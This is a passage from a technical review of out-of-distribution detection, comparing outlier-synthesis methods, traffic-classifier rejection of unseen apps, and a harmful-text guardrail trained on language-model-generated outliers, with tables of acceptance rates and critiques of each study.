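VOS has no rejection class. Du and colleagues tried one, and it did worse than the energy loss. With the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, as known classes, the unknown acceptance rate was 65.3% with a rejection class and 47.5% with the energy loss. The rate for plain energy with no outliers was 56.9%, also lower than with the rejection class, though plain energy had a slightly worse AUROC. Du and colleagues suggest that the extra class makes the main classification task harder.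 Bitterwolf and colleagues had found little difference between the two approaches when the outliers were real pictures, so the disadvantage may be specific to outliers this close to the known classes.

### What VOS gained

The table shows how often unknowns were accepted in three tests. The first two tests use objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, checked by hand to exclude any known class. These objects are nearer to the known classes than textures or house numbers are, but not as near as an unseen breed of dog would be. The third test uses unknowns far from the known classes, and its figures are averages over six image collections.

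| Training outliers | PASCAL VOC objects | Road objects | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, energy score | 56.9% | 60.1% | 33.0% |
| Pictures from a GAN | 60.9% | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| VOS | 47.5% | 44.3% | 24.9% |

VOS beat the GAN in all three tests, but it still accepted almost half of the unknown objects in the first two. Du and colleagues also compared sources of outliers on PASCAL VOC:

| Training outliers | AUROC |
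|---|---|
| Known feature vectors with noise added | 68.0% |
| None, energy score | 83.7% |
| Pictures from a GAN | 83.7% |
| Pure random noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real photographs from another collection | 90.2% |

Pure noise, placed without regard to the known classes, gave nearly half of VOS's improvement over plain energy, so careful placement at the class edge accounts for only part of the benefit. Adding noise to known vectors hurt performance badly, presumably because many of the noisy vectors were still ordinary members of their class. Using real photographs as outliers worked slightly better than VOS, though that comparison also used a different loss.

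### Nearest neighbours in place of Gaussians

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, dropped the Gaussian assumption, which they considered too restrictive for complicated data. Their method, NPOS, makes outliers in three steps:

1. It applies the nearest-neighbour score to the training vectors themselves. Those with the largest distances lie in sparse regions and count as boundary points.
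2. It scatters several candidates around each boundary point by adding random noise: v ~ N(h(x_i), σ²I). Here I is the identity matrix, so the noise is equally strong in every direction.
3. It keeps the candidate farthest from its own k-th nearest neighbour in the training data.

NPOS can follow the shape of a long or curved class, which a Gaussian would describe badly. It also discards candidate outliers that land among the training data of any class. It then trains a small network to separate outliers from real vectors, but doesn't use its output for detection. At test time, NPOS compares an input with a prototype vector for each class and uses a softmax probability, so the outliers help only by changing the features.

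NPOS also changes the classification loss to pull each class's examples close to its prototype. To find out how much each change contributed, Tao and colleagues gave VOS the same loss and, separately, took it away from NPOS. They used 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as known classes. The unknown acceptance rates below are averages over four collections of far unknowns:

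| Sampling method | Ordinary loss | Loss for compact classes |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| NPOS | 17.9% | 5.8% |

The new sampling lowered the rate by only 1.3 points with the ordinary loss, but by 9.3 with the compact one. A nearest-neighbour score with no outliers also reached 17.9%, so NPOS needed a good feature space before its outliers helped much. OWCP similarly depended on its pre-training.

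NPOS's advantage was smaller on the full ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes. NPOS accepted 37.9% of unknowns and the improved VOS accepted 41.3%, while both had AUROCs of about 91.2%. On two of the four collections of unknowns, both made up of photographs of scenes, NPOS accepted about seven percentage points more than the improved VOS.

### Chains of outliers between classes

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that VOS and NPOS sample only narrow regions near the class edges, so their outliers lack variety. Their method, HamOS, produces a chain of outliers in which each one starts from the last. It scales all vectors to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and begins a chain midway between two neighbouring classes u and v:

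b = (μ_u + μ_v) / ‖μ_u + μ_v‖

It measures how strange a point z is by its average distance to the k-th nearest member of each class:

P(z) = ½ (‖z − z_u(k)‖ + ‖z − z_v(k)‖)

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method borrowed from mechanics, then moves the point. It treats z as a ball on a landscape of height U(z) = −log P(z), so strange places are low. It gives the ball a random push q and follows its path over the sphere in small steps. The ball's total energy, unrelated to the energy score, is

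H(z, q) = U(z) + ½‖q‖²

An exact path would keep H constant. The steps are approximate, so H can change. If H falls, the method always accepts the new position; otherwise it accepts with probability exp(H_old − H_new). HamOS adds a second check that rejects positions where known examples are much denser than at the starting point. Each accepted position becomes a training outlier and the start of the next move.

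The midpoint between two classes is not very strange by this measure, so the ball starts high and tends to roll outwards. HamOS stops the chain long before it settles into a stable pattern. A single chain can therefore supply outliers both between the classes and well away from them.

Li and Zhang compared the methods on far unknowns, starting from the same pretrained networks. CIDER, which trains for compact and well-separated classes without any outliers, is the most useful baseline because HamOS uses CIDER's loss too. The figures are average unknown acceptance rates:

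| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
| NPOS | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| CIDER, no outliers | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

HamOS improves on CIDER by 5.8 points with ten known classes, 3.0 with 100 and 1.7 with 1,000. These gains are a fair estimate of what its outliers contribute, though HamOS also keeps an ordinary classification layer that CIDER lacks. VOS's rate on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of about 21 points between runs, so a single run is a poor estimate of it. VOS and NPOS also ranked in the opposite order on ImageNet from the one Tao and colleagues found with a different network.

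Unknowns that resembled the known classes were harder to detect. HamOS beat every other method when CIFAR-10 was the known set and the unknowns came from CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, which contain similar kinds of objects. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, no method was consistently best.

### Directions in which the data hardly vary

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, prioritize unknown inputs that resemble the known classes, because an unseen breed of dog is a more realistic problem for a dog classifier than a picture of a bedroom. Their method, GCOS, generates outliers by moving away from a class average in directions where real members of the class hardly vary. Vernekar and colleagues had earlier done something similar with whole images.

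GCOS finds these directions with principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. It sets aside the leading directions that together explain 90% of the variance and picks a direction v from the rest. The outlier is

z = μ + αv

To choose α, GCOS measures the Mahalanobis distances of held-out known examples and finds the 95th and 99th percentiles, q₉₅ and q₉₉. It then searches for the two values of α at which z's distance equals q₉₅ and q₉₉, and picks α at random between them. The resulting outlier is more unusual than most known examples, but still close enough to them that the network learns something from rejecting it.

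A GCOS outlier is extremely unusual in one direction, whereas a VOS outlier is slightly unusual in many. If v has variance λ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of z is α²/λ, because z equals the mean in every other direction. The main experiments used 128 features. If these were exactly Gaussian, q₉₅ would be about 155, so α would be about 12.5 standard deviations along v.

The training loss requires outliers to have a higher energy than known examples by a margin m:

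L = average of max(0, E(known) − E(outlier) + m)

The paper prints the energy without its minus sign, which would reward the opposite. This is presumably a misprint.

Karzanov and Detyniecki report four near-unknown tests. For dog breeds and eye diseases, the unknowns are new classes. The recoloured digits are familiar digits in unfamiliar colours, which is novelty of form, and the defective goods are damaged examples of known products. The table gives unknown acceptance rates:

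| Method | Dog breeds | Eye diseases | Recoloured digits | Defective goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 80.0% | 81.5% | 32.5% | 27.7% |
| VOS | 5.0% | 80.0% | 18.5% | 70.8% |
| GCOS, main result | 0.0% | 73.0% | 1.0% | 23.1% |
| GCOS, average of five runs | 24.0% | 80.0% | 23.5% | 3.1% |

The main results favour GCOS on every dataset, but its five-run averages are worse than VOS's single result on dogs and digits and equal to it on eye diseases. GCOS keeps a clear advantage only on defective goods. The dog test seems to have used only about 20 unknown photographs, since the rates in the main results for all the outlier-trained models are multiples of 5%. Rejecting all 20 would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 14%.

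GCOS also did worse than Gaussian outliers on a standard test where the unknowns resemble the known set. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the unknowns, GCOS accepted 72.5% of the unknowns and the Gaussian version accepted 49.0%. With the two sets swapped, the rates were 89.5% and 80.0%. The methods performed similarly on unknowns that differ more from the known set. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known set, GCOS accepted 27.6% of these unknowns on average and VOS accepted 28.4%.

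The evidence that feature-space outliers help is therefore much stronger for far unknowns than for near ones. Most unseen misuse would presumably be near, because it would arrive as ordinary requests in the same language as other requests.

### How much of the space can outliers cover?

The features in Du and colleagues' object detector have 1,024 dimensions. If we whiten them, so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, each class is a round cloud under VOS's assumptions. A point's squared distance from the centre is then the sum of 1,024 squared standard normal numbers. That sum averages 1,024, so a typical point lies about √1,024 = 32 from the centre. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, so few points are much closer or farther. The farthest of 10,000 draws lies about 34.7 from the centre, only 8% farther than a typical point.

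The outliers are also very far from one another. For N random directions in d dimensions, the largest cosine between any of them and a given direction is roughly

cos θ ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

With a million outliers, this is √(2 × 13.8 / 1,024), or about 0.16, an angle of about 80 degrees. Even the outlier closest in direction to a given unknown is therefore nearly at right angles to it.

Suppose that unknown is also 34.7 from the centre. Its nearest outlier is about 45 away, so the unknown is closer to the centre of the known class than to any of the million outliers. A typical known example is about 47 away, only slightly farther than the nearest outlier. We would need more than 10¹⁵⁰ outliers to have a good chance of placing one within 45 degrees of the unknown. VOS would produce about 120,000 in its PASCAL VOC run, at one per class in each of the last 6,000 training steps.

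If a detector had to see an outlier near each future unknown, feature-space sampling would be hopeless. There are two replies.

**A classifier generalises between outliers.** It doesn't need an example in every direction if it can learn a rule that applies to all of them. In the whitened example, the rule "reject everything more than 33.2 from the centre" would accept 95% of known examples and reject outliers in every direction, and a few hundred outliers might be enough to learn it. Pure noise succeeded in Du and colleagues' comparison even though it did not trace the edge of any class, which fits this reply.

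But that rule is a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no outliers. On PASCAL VOC, it also accepted 96.5% of the unknown COCO objects, so most of them were evidently not far enough from the known classes by that measure. If outliers help with such unknowns, the network must learn something other than this rule from them, or training on them must change the features themselves.

VOS's energy score couldn't easily express the distance rule anyway, because it depends on the features only through the logits. PASCAL VOC has 20 known classes, so the score reduces 1,024 dimensions to about 20 numbers. An outlier that is 8% farther from the average in a random direction has logits that deviate about 8% more than a typical known example's, which is well within the normal variation. Under VOS's assumptions, its outliers should therefore be hard to distinguish from known data. Since training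 on them does help, the real feature space is probably quite different from the Gaussian model.

Features of real data are often strongly correlated, so a class may vary mainly in a few dozen directions, far fewer than the feature space has. If there were 20 such directions, the nearest of a million random outliers would typically be about 33 degrees from a given unknown instead of 80. An extreme draw would also stand out much more, because the most extreme of 10,000 points would lie about 7.3 from the centre, 65% farther than a typical point at about 4.4.

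VOS would get only part of this benefit. Its density formula rescales every direction to have the same variance, so each of the thousand directions with almost no variation counts as much as each of the 20 that matter. To get the rest, VOS would have to ignore the minor directions when choosing its extreme draws, but a new class may differ from the known ones in exactly those directions. GCOS searches those directions, but must then choose among many of them.

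### What would settle the question

One useful measurement is the effective number of dimensions, which researchers can calculate from the variances λᵢ along the principal directions:

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

D is 1,024 if the data vary equally in 1,024 directions, and 20 if they vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the rest. A low D for known data would make coverage more plausible, but only if real unknowns differ from the known classes in the same few directions. Researchers would therefore have to measure both D and the directions in which real unknowns differ.

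A more direct test would record the angle between each real unknown and its nearest training outlier, and compare unknowns at similar distances from the known classes. If the detector accepts more unknowns as the angle grows, coverage limits its performance. If the angle makes no difference, the detector is generalising between outliers. The result would be more convincing if a whole group of directions were left out of the generated samples and the detector were then tested on unknowns in those directions.

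Researchers could also vary the number of outliers while keeping their distance from the class fixed. Steady improvement, rather than an early plateau, would suggest that gaps between outliers matter. Du and colleagues ran a similar experiment, keeping between one and ten outliers per class. On a tuning set of known pictures with added noise, AUROC fell from 83.4% with one outlier to 74.3% with ten. But the extra outliers were also less extreme, so either their number or their position could explain the drop.

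The equivalent test for a guardrail would leave whole harm categories out of training and measure where their requests fall in the guardrail's feature space. We can't infer this from the image results, because D depends on the network and its training data, and a new kind of misuse may not differ from known requests the way a new breed of dog differs from known breeds.

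## A re-test of unknown-application rejection

Researchers usually test a traffic classifier by splitting one collection of flows at random into a training set and a test set. If flows from the same recording end up in both, which is called leakage, the classifier can score well by recognising the recording, and may do much worse on the same app on another day. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl) measures how much leakage matters, then tests how well a network rejects apps it was not trained on.

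### One model, two scores

Their first dataset, 5G Traffic, has 75 recordings of 15 apps, with one app per recording. The classifier had to sort flows into six kinds of service, such as video conferencing and online games. With a random split, it reached a macro-F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores) of 99.2. When each recording had to stay on one side of the split, the same model and code scored 56.7. Both figures are averages over eight training runs.

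The network's inputs included no addresses or recording identifiers, but it could presumably still recognise a recording from packet sizes and timings, which depend on the device and the network conditions as well as the app. Sharma and colleagues also trained a simple decision tree on the recording's identifier alone. It scored 98.3 with the random split and exactly 0 with the strict one.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Some apps have only one or two recordings, so the strict split can put an entire app in the test set. In one split, Zepeto was the only metaverse app in training, and all the Roblox flows were in the test set. The choice of model also mattered, since boosted decision trees that used 13 summary statistics per flow scored 84.9 with the strict split.

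A random split does not always inflate scores, either. On CESNET-QUIC22, a month of traffic from a national backbone network, the model scored about 78 whether the researchers split flows at random, by day, in date order or by client. Its score fell to 58.8 only when the test flows went to servers absent from training.

### What leakage implies for earlier results

*Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar drops on USTC-TFC, one of the datasets used to test OWCP. Two pre-trained traffic models scored about 99 with a random split and 75 when all connections opened by the same machine were kept in either the training set or the test set. On ISCXVPN, another dataset, their scores fell from 78 and 73 to about 23.

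OWCP discards addresses and ports, which should reduce the problem. In a separate experiment by Yu and colleagues, using all the same source addresses in the training and test sets raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points when the classifier's input included identifiers, but by only about 8 points when it didn't. However, the 5G model's input also excluded identifiers, and its score still fell sharply.

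*Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) points out that many traffic studies split individual flows at random. *NetCoFi* (2026) treats splitting by flow as the stricter option because it keeps the packets of one flow together. High scores from such splits are therefore unreliable estimates of performance on new recordings, but the size of the error depends on the dataset. Comparing methods on the same split is safer, though their ranking can also change with the split. On 5G Traffic, AppScanner, a 2016 method, beat the neural model by 7 points when recordings stayed together and lost by 18 when the split followed date order.

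Leakage could also inflate results on unknown apps. With a random split, the known test flows come from recordings that the network trained on, while the unknown flows come from recordings it has never seen. A detector could do well by rejecting every unfamiliar recording, but in real use it would also reject new recordings of known apps. A summary score can hide this inflation. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), random splitting raised the share of attacks detected from about 80% to 94% but left macro-F1 almost unchanged.

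The equivalent leak for a guardrail would be testing it on prompts built from the same templates as its training prompts.

### Rejecting three unseen apps

For the open-set test, Sharma and colleagues withheld three apps from training: Microsoft Teams, the game Teamfight Tactics and the game-streaming service GeForce Now. The test set had 7,509 flows from these apps and 25,350 from known ones. They trained the network 15 times with different random seeds. They applied four rejection rules to the same feature vectors, so any difference in results between the rules comes from the rules themselves.

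Their preferred rule represents each known class k by a prototype μ_k, the average of its training vectors. It scores a flow's vector z by its cosine similarity to the nearest prototype:

s(z) = max over classes k of (z · μ_k) / (‖z‖ ‖μ_k‖)

A score of 1 means that the flow points in exactly the same direction as a prototype. The table gives averages over the 15 runs, with standard deviations:

| Rejection rule | AUROC | Unknown acceptance rate |
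|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.5% ± 5.8 | 55.9% ± 10.7 |
| Energy | 89.6% ± 4.6 | 36.1% ± 11.8 |
| Nearest prototype | 92.9% ± 2.3 | 35.9% ± 11.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.5% ± 2.1 | 32.8% ± 10.4 |

The paper's headline figures are slightly different, at 34% for the nearest prototype and 61% for softmax. With either set of figures, the gap is too large to be due to the random seeds, since an average over 15 runs has a standard error of about three points. But every run used the same three unknown apps, and other apps might give a different gap.

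Sharma and colleagues conclude that distance-based rejection beats softmax thresholding. But the energy rule doesn't use a distance, and it accepted about as many unknowns as the prototype rule. A better explanation may be that softmax, unlike the other three rules, only compares the known classes with one another. Even the best rule accepted a third of the unknown flows.

### The cost of separating known classes

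Sharma and colleagues had expected their training method to improve the rejection of unknown applications. It included several loss terms that pull flows of the same class together and push different classes apart. In a test they had planned in advance, they removed all of these terms, and rejection improved. The prototype rule's unknown acceptance rate fell from 34.1% to 25.2%, and its AUROC rose from 91.9% to 94.9%.

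To find out why, they measured how well each of five versions of the network separated the known classes:

separation = average cosine within classes − average cosine between classes

Separation had a correlation of −0.88 with AUROC, so the versions that separated known classes best tended to be worst at rejecting unknowns.

Their explanation is that spreading the classes out leaves less empty space for unknowns to fall into. Suppose the feature space is a circle and the detector accepts anything within 15 degrees of one of three prototypes. If the prototypes are at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, it accepts a single arc of 50 degrees. If they are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, it accepts three arcs totalling 90 degrees, and an unknown that lands at random is almost twice as likely to be accepted.

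This is less convincing in the network's actual feature space, which has 256 dimensions. A random direction there has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the nearest of a dozen widely spread prototypes, so almost all of the space is empty however the classes are arranged. Unknown flows that land near a prototype probably share features with that class. As with OWCP's pre-training, training the network only to separate known apps may also discard features that would reveal an unknown one. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a severe form of this in networks trained on a single domain, whose features end up using very few directions.

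The correlation is also weak evidence. With only five data points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.99 to 0. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the five versions also differed in other ways.

Image studies give mixed results. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that unknowns tend to fall between known classes, as a fox falls between cats and dogs, so moving the classes apart should make unknowns easier to spot. Their method, CIDER, is the outlier-free baseline from the HamOS comparison. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, it lowered the unknown acceptance rate from 60.2% to 46.9% compared with ordinary contrastive training. The loss term that spreads classes apart raised average AUROC by two points, but when the unknowns were photographs of places, it lowered AUROC from 79.6% to 73.4%.

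Most of those unknowns were far from the known classes. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared CIDER and VOS on near unknowns. CIDER did better with the ten known classes of CIFAR-10 (AUROC 90.7% against 87.7%) but worse with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 (73.1% against 80.9%).

The evidence also conflicts on a separate change, making each class more compact. *SmoothOperator* (2026) recommends classes that are both compact and well separated. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of one network and found that layers with more compact classes detected unknowns better, with a correlation of 0.77. But in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7% when Ray added a loss that makes classes more compact.

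### What this means for boundary outliers

Sharma and colleagues didn't train on outliers, so their results don't settle whether boundary outliers would help. Training on them could push the known classes further apart and make rejection worse, as the other loss terms did. But it also rewards the network for keeping features that distinguish a known class from its surroundings.

The closest evidence comes from images. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) reports an experiment with collected outliers that closely resembled the known classes. Some training methods pulled the features of known classes towards the origin, where they overlapped with the outliers, the unknowns and one another. Adding a rejection class counteracted this collapse, which is some support for combining boundary outliers with a rejection class. However, Du and colleagues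 found that a rejection class did worse than an energy loss when they trained on VOS's outliers.

A direct test would train the same network with and without boundary outliers, use separate recordings for training and testing, and measure both how well the network separates classes and how often it accepts unseen apps.

### Disguised traffic

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether changes to the traffic could hide an app from the classifier. Adding random padding to packets, inserting dummy packets and rounding packet sizes up to multiples of 128 bytes used 8% to 17% more bandwidth and barely affected classification. Only two schemes made classification much worse: padding every packet to the largest size the network allows, and sending padded traffic at a constant rate. Each used 2.28 times the original bandwidth.

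They changed only the test traffic and didn't retrain the classifier, which may exaggerate the effect of the high-overhead schemes. When Yu and colleagues blanked out IP addresses in the test data alone, the two pre-trained models lost 11 to 13 points on USTC-TFC. Retraining them on data with blank addresses recovered almost all of the loss. Padding removes different information, so retraining might help less against it.

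The experiment measured classification rather than rejection. If padding makes a known app unrecognisable, a detector might reject it as unknown, and the padding would then draw attention to the app. Someone hiding an unknown app needs padding to make it look like a known one, and we can't tell from these results whether it does.

### Unseen services on the darknet

The three withheld apps are a small sample of unknowns. *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* describes a broader test on four anonymity networks: Tor, I2P, FreeNet and ZeroNet. Saleem, Islam and Islam withheld one service at a time, such as email or video, trained on the rest, and then tested on everything. Their rejection rule was a threshold on the classifier's highest class probability. The table gives macro-F1 for XGBoost, the better of their two classifiers in most of these tests:

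| Network | All services known | One service unseen, no rejection | One service unseen, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 78.5 | 56.4 | 64.9 |
| I2P | 88.8 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| FreeNet | 95.9 | 63.6 | 66.3 |
| ZeroNet | 89.8 | 66.4 | 69.6 |

Part of the initial drop is unavoidable, since a classifier that must choose a known service gets every unknown flow wrong, so the small recovery is more informative. On I2P, the classifier's average confidence was 92.3% for known services and 92.9% for unknown ones, so no confidence threshold could separate them well. Rejection worked best on Tor, where the averages were 81.2% and 67.7%.

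The classifier labelled 88% of unseen FreeNet video traffic as browsing and 83% of unseen I2P file-sharing traffic as file transfer. Both are near unknowns, whose traffic resembles that of a known service. Saleem and colleagues didn't test distance-based rules, which might have done better if the features captured a difference that the confidence score didn't reflect.

### How much to reject

The results so far mostly use a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, but a different threshold can change which method looks best. *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025) compared two detectors while varying the rejection rate, the share of all traffic a detector rejects. ODIN rescales the softmax probabilities and slightly perturbs each input. GradBP measures how strongly an input would change the network if training continued.

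The first task was to tell harmless traffic from malware, with unseen kinds of malware as the unknowns:

| Share of all traffic rejected | Unknowns caught, ODIN | Unknowns caught, GradBP | Known flows rejected, ODIN | Known flows rejected, GradBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% | 41% | 33% |

The methods are indistinguishable at a rejection rate of 10%, and GradBP is far better at 50%. On a second task with eight kinds of harmless traffic, ODIN did better at the higher rates. At a rejection rate of 50%, it caught 92% of unknowns, while GradBP caught 84%.

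A fixed rejection rate also makes results depend on how common unknowns are. Judging from the figures, about a quarter of the flows in the malware test were unknown, so a detector that rejects 10% of all flows could catch at most 40% of the unknowns. An operator usually won't know the share of unknowns in advance.

Meiri and colleagues also trained a rejection class on real outliers. It caught 86% of unknowns in the malware test and 54% in the other test, while rejecting only about 2% of known flows in each. They call the malware result inconclusive, but ODIN and GradBP caught only about 30% when rejecting a similar share of known flows. However, the comparison favours the rejection class because its training outliers came from the same datasets as the test unknowns. Those outliers should have covered the unknowns unusually well, yet the rejection class still missed almost half of them in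 the other test.

### Confident mistakes about near unknowns

A service that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss unknowns that the classifier confidently mistakes for something familiar, like the video traffic on FreeNet. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied this problem with images in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. They measured how many unknowns the detector accepted among those to which a classifier gave at least 90% confidence.

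Replacing an older image network with a much stronger one made this worse. On a set of aircraft models, the share of known aircraft correctly identified and accepted rose from 10.1% to 49.5%, but the share of confident unknowns that a softmax threshold accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%.

Their method, EGUR-A, lets the classifier propose a class and then checks whether the input really belongs there. It asks whether the input is close enough to that class's training examples, closer to them than to those of any other class, surrounded mainly by examples of that class, and clearly nearer to its average than to any other. Each check gives a strength s_j between 0 and 1, and the weakest one sets the local risk:

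r_local = 1 − min over checks j of s_j

A very good result on one check therefore can't compensate for failing another. EGUR-A also measures a residual risk r_res, based on how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which known data vary. It rejects the input if the weighted sum is too high:

r = α r_local + (1 − α) r_res

Chen and colleagues compared the methods at thresholds that reject the same share of known images. ViM, the strongest rival, also uses the residual:

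| | Birds | Aircraft | Difficult ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images rejected by every method | 41.1% | 69.8% | 23.8% |
| Confident unknowns accepted, softmax | 26.1% | 32.6% | 84.7% |
| Confident unknowns accepted, ViM | 24.6% | 9.7% | 36.0% |
| Confident unknowns accepted, EGUR-A | 19.8% | 7.1% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A accepted the fewest confident unknowns in all three tests. On aircraft and ImageNet, however, its advantage over ViM was small, and it accepted slightly more unknowns overall than ViM did. Rejecting 70% of known aircraft would also be unacceptable for most services.

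The method chooses α using only known images, then usually shifts it one step towards the residual. Without that shift, EGUR-A would have accepted 11.0% of confident unknowns on aircraft, more than ViM. Chen and colleagues justify the shift partly by this result, so the aircraft test isn't entirely independent of the unknowns. But in a separate check on cars, the same rule picked the best of the weights they tried.

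EGUR-A leaves the network's features unchanged, so it can't separate unknowns that lie entirely among the known examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on difficult examples close to the known classes could improve the features.

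## A rejection class trained on text outliers written by a language model

A language model can write outliers from a plain-language description. Abbas and colleagues used this method to train rejection classes for several text classifiers, including some that detect toxicity, sentiment and harmful language model output. Their work on harmful output is the closest published test of generated outliers on harm categories.

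That test uses BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe and sorted into 14 harm categories. The known data come from one category, "non-violent unethical behavior". The unknowns are mathematics, computer code and two groups of other harm categories.

### From a description to a training set

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, generates both far and near outliers. For a classifier of harmful text, the far outliers are mathematics and code, and the near outliers are other kinds of harmful text. The prompts for the near outliers name and define each category of harm. Abbas and colleagues then filter the generated text and train on what remains.

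The output of any generator of this kind needs some filtering, because it doesn't always fall outside the known classes. A model asked for examples of hate speech may write something merely rude, which could easily belong to the known class of non-violent unethical behavior. Training on it as an outlier would teach the classifier to reject inputs it should recognise. OWCP's generator had a similar problem with traffic, but its training objective rewarded imitation of the known apps, whereas a language model can at least be told to avoid the known classes.

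"Near" is less precise here than it was for feature-space outliers. VOS and GCOS place each outlier at a chosen distance from a known class, whereas a prompt specifies only a topic. Two examples of the same harm could land in the classifier's feature space with one among the known examples and the other far from them. The prompts therefore control which topics the outliers cover, but not whether the outliers surround the known classes.

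Image researchers have tried to control both. *SynOOD*, the method in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), generates a picture, scores it with a detector and uses the gradient of that score to adjust the next version. After several rounds, the picture lies near the boundary between known and unknown. Text is harder to adjust like this because it consists of separate words, and a small change to a word's numerical representation rarely produces another word.

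### Two known classes and one rejection class

The classifier is built on Llama-2 13B, an older and smaller Meta model, and has three outputs. Two are the known classes of the original task, such as toxic and non-toxic. The third is the rejection class, which is trained on the generated outliers.

Suppose a classifier with this layout gives a text logits of 2 for safe, 4 for unsafe and 3 for unknown. The softmax probabilities are 9%, 67% and 24%. If the classifier rejects only texts with an unknown probability above 30%, it accepts this one as known and labels it unsafe. A guardrail would block the text, but if that kind of harm was absent from training, the text still counts as a failure in the unknown acceptance rates below.

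### Perfect on mathematics, poor on other harms

The classifier trained on generated outliers accepted 0.00% of both the mathematics and the code. It accepted 55.78% of the texts in one group of other harm categories and 66.38% in another.

The perfect scores on mathematics and code matter less for a guardrail than they seem to. Both have distinctive vocabulary and notation, so they are easy to tell from conversations about unethical behavior. They are also ordinary uses of a chatbot, so a guardrail for a general assistant would have to include them in its safe class instead of rejecting them as "unknown". New kinds of misuse are more likely to resemble the near unknowns.

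The near results are still better than guessing. The threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, so a classifier that couldn't distinguish known from unknown inputs would also accept 95% of the unknown ones. The generated outliers lowered that rate by 39 points for the first group and 29 points for the second.

Abbas and colleagues also trained the classifier on real outliers, which gives an idea of how much better it could have done:

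| Unknown inputs | Accepted, generated outliers | Accepted, real outliers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of other harms | 55.78% | 22.00% | 33.78 points |
| Second group of other harms | 66.38% | 50.56% | 15.82 points |

### Overlap and generation loss

Each failure has two parts. Overlap is the share of unknowns that the classifier accepts even when trained on real outliers, and generation loss is the additional share it accepts when trained on generated ones instead. In the first group, overlap is 22.00 points and generation loss is 33.78, so generation loss makes up about 61% of the failure. In the second group, overlap is 50.56 points and generation loss is 15.82, or about 24% of the failure.

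Better generated text could help considerably with the first group. With the second, the classifier would still accept half of the unknowns even if the generator matched the real outliers perfectly, so that group needs a different remedy.

Much of the overlap may come from the categories themselves. Abbas and colleagues note that the harm labels can overlap. For example, a question about how to spread a rumour about a colleague's religion is both unethical and discriminatory. If such a question appears among the unknowns, it may also fit a known category, so it would be reasonable for the classifier to label it as known.

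A simple model shows how extensive the overlap would have to be. Suppose that a share s of the unknowns has exactly the same distribution as the known data, and that an ideal classifier can separate all the others. A threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs then accepts 95% of that share:

unknown acceptance rate = 0.95 × s

Solving 50.56% = 0.95 × s gives s ≈ 53% for the second group, and the same calculation gives s ≈ 23% for the first. More than half of the second group would therefore have to be indistinguishable from non-violent unethical behavior. That is possible with such a broadly named category, but the classifier may also be failing to learn differences that a person could see.

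The split is only approximate, partly because a classifier trained on a limited number of real outliers isn't ideal. With more examples or a stronger model, the 50.56% rate might fall, which would mean that some of the apparent overlap was a failure of training.

Real outliers may also have an unfair advantage. If they come from the same collection as the test unknowns, the two share not only a subject but also a style, such as typical answer length and favoured phrases. A classifier could use these incidental features to reject the unknowns, much as the traffic classifiers recognised individual recordings. Generated text would lack some of these features, which would make the overlap look too small and the generation loss too large.

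Subtracting the rates also assumes that the classifier trained on generated text accepts every unknown that the other accepts, when it might reject some of them. In the first group, the share accepted by both could be anything from 0% to 22.00%, so the share accepted only after training on generated text is between 33.78% and 55.78%. In the second group, that share is between 15.82% and 49.44%. Subtraction gives the lowest value in each range, and finding the true value would require comparing the classifiers' results on individual texts.

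Both rates come from a single threshold, and a different threshold would give a different split. Two classifiers can differ widely when they accept 95% of known inputs but only slightly when they accept 90%.

### The generator knew which harms were coming

The larger problem with the test is that the prompts given to Llama 3 name and define the categories later used as unknowns. The classifier never trains on real examples from those categories, but the person writing the prompts knows exactly which categories to prepare it for.

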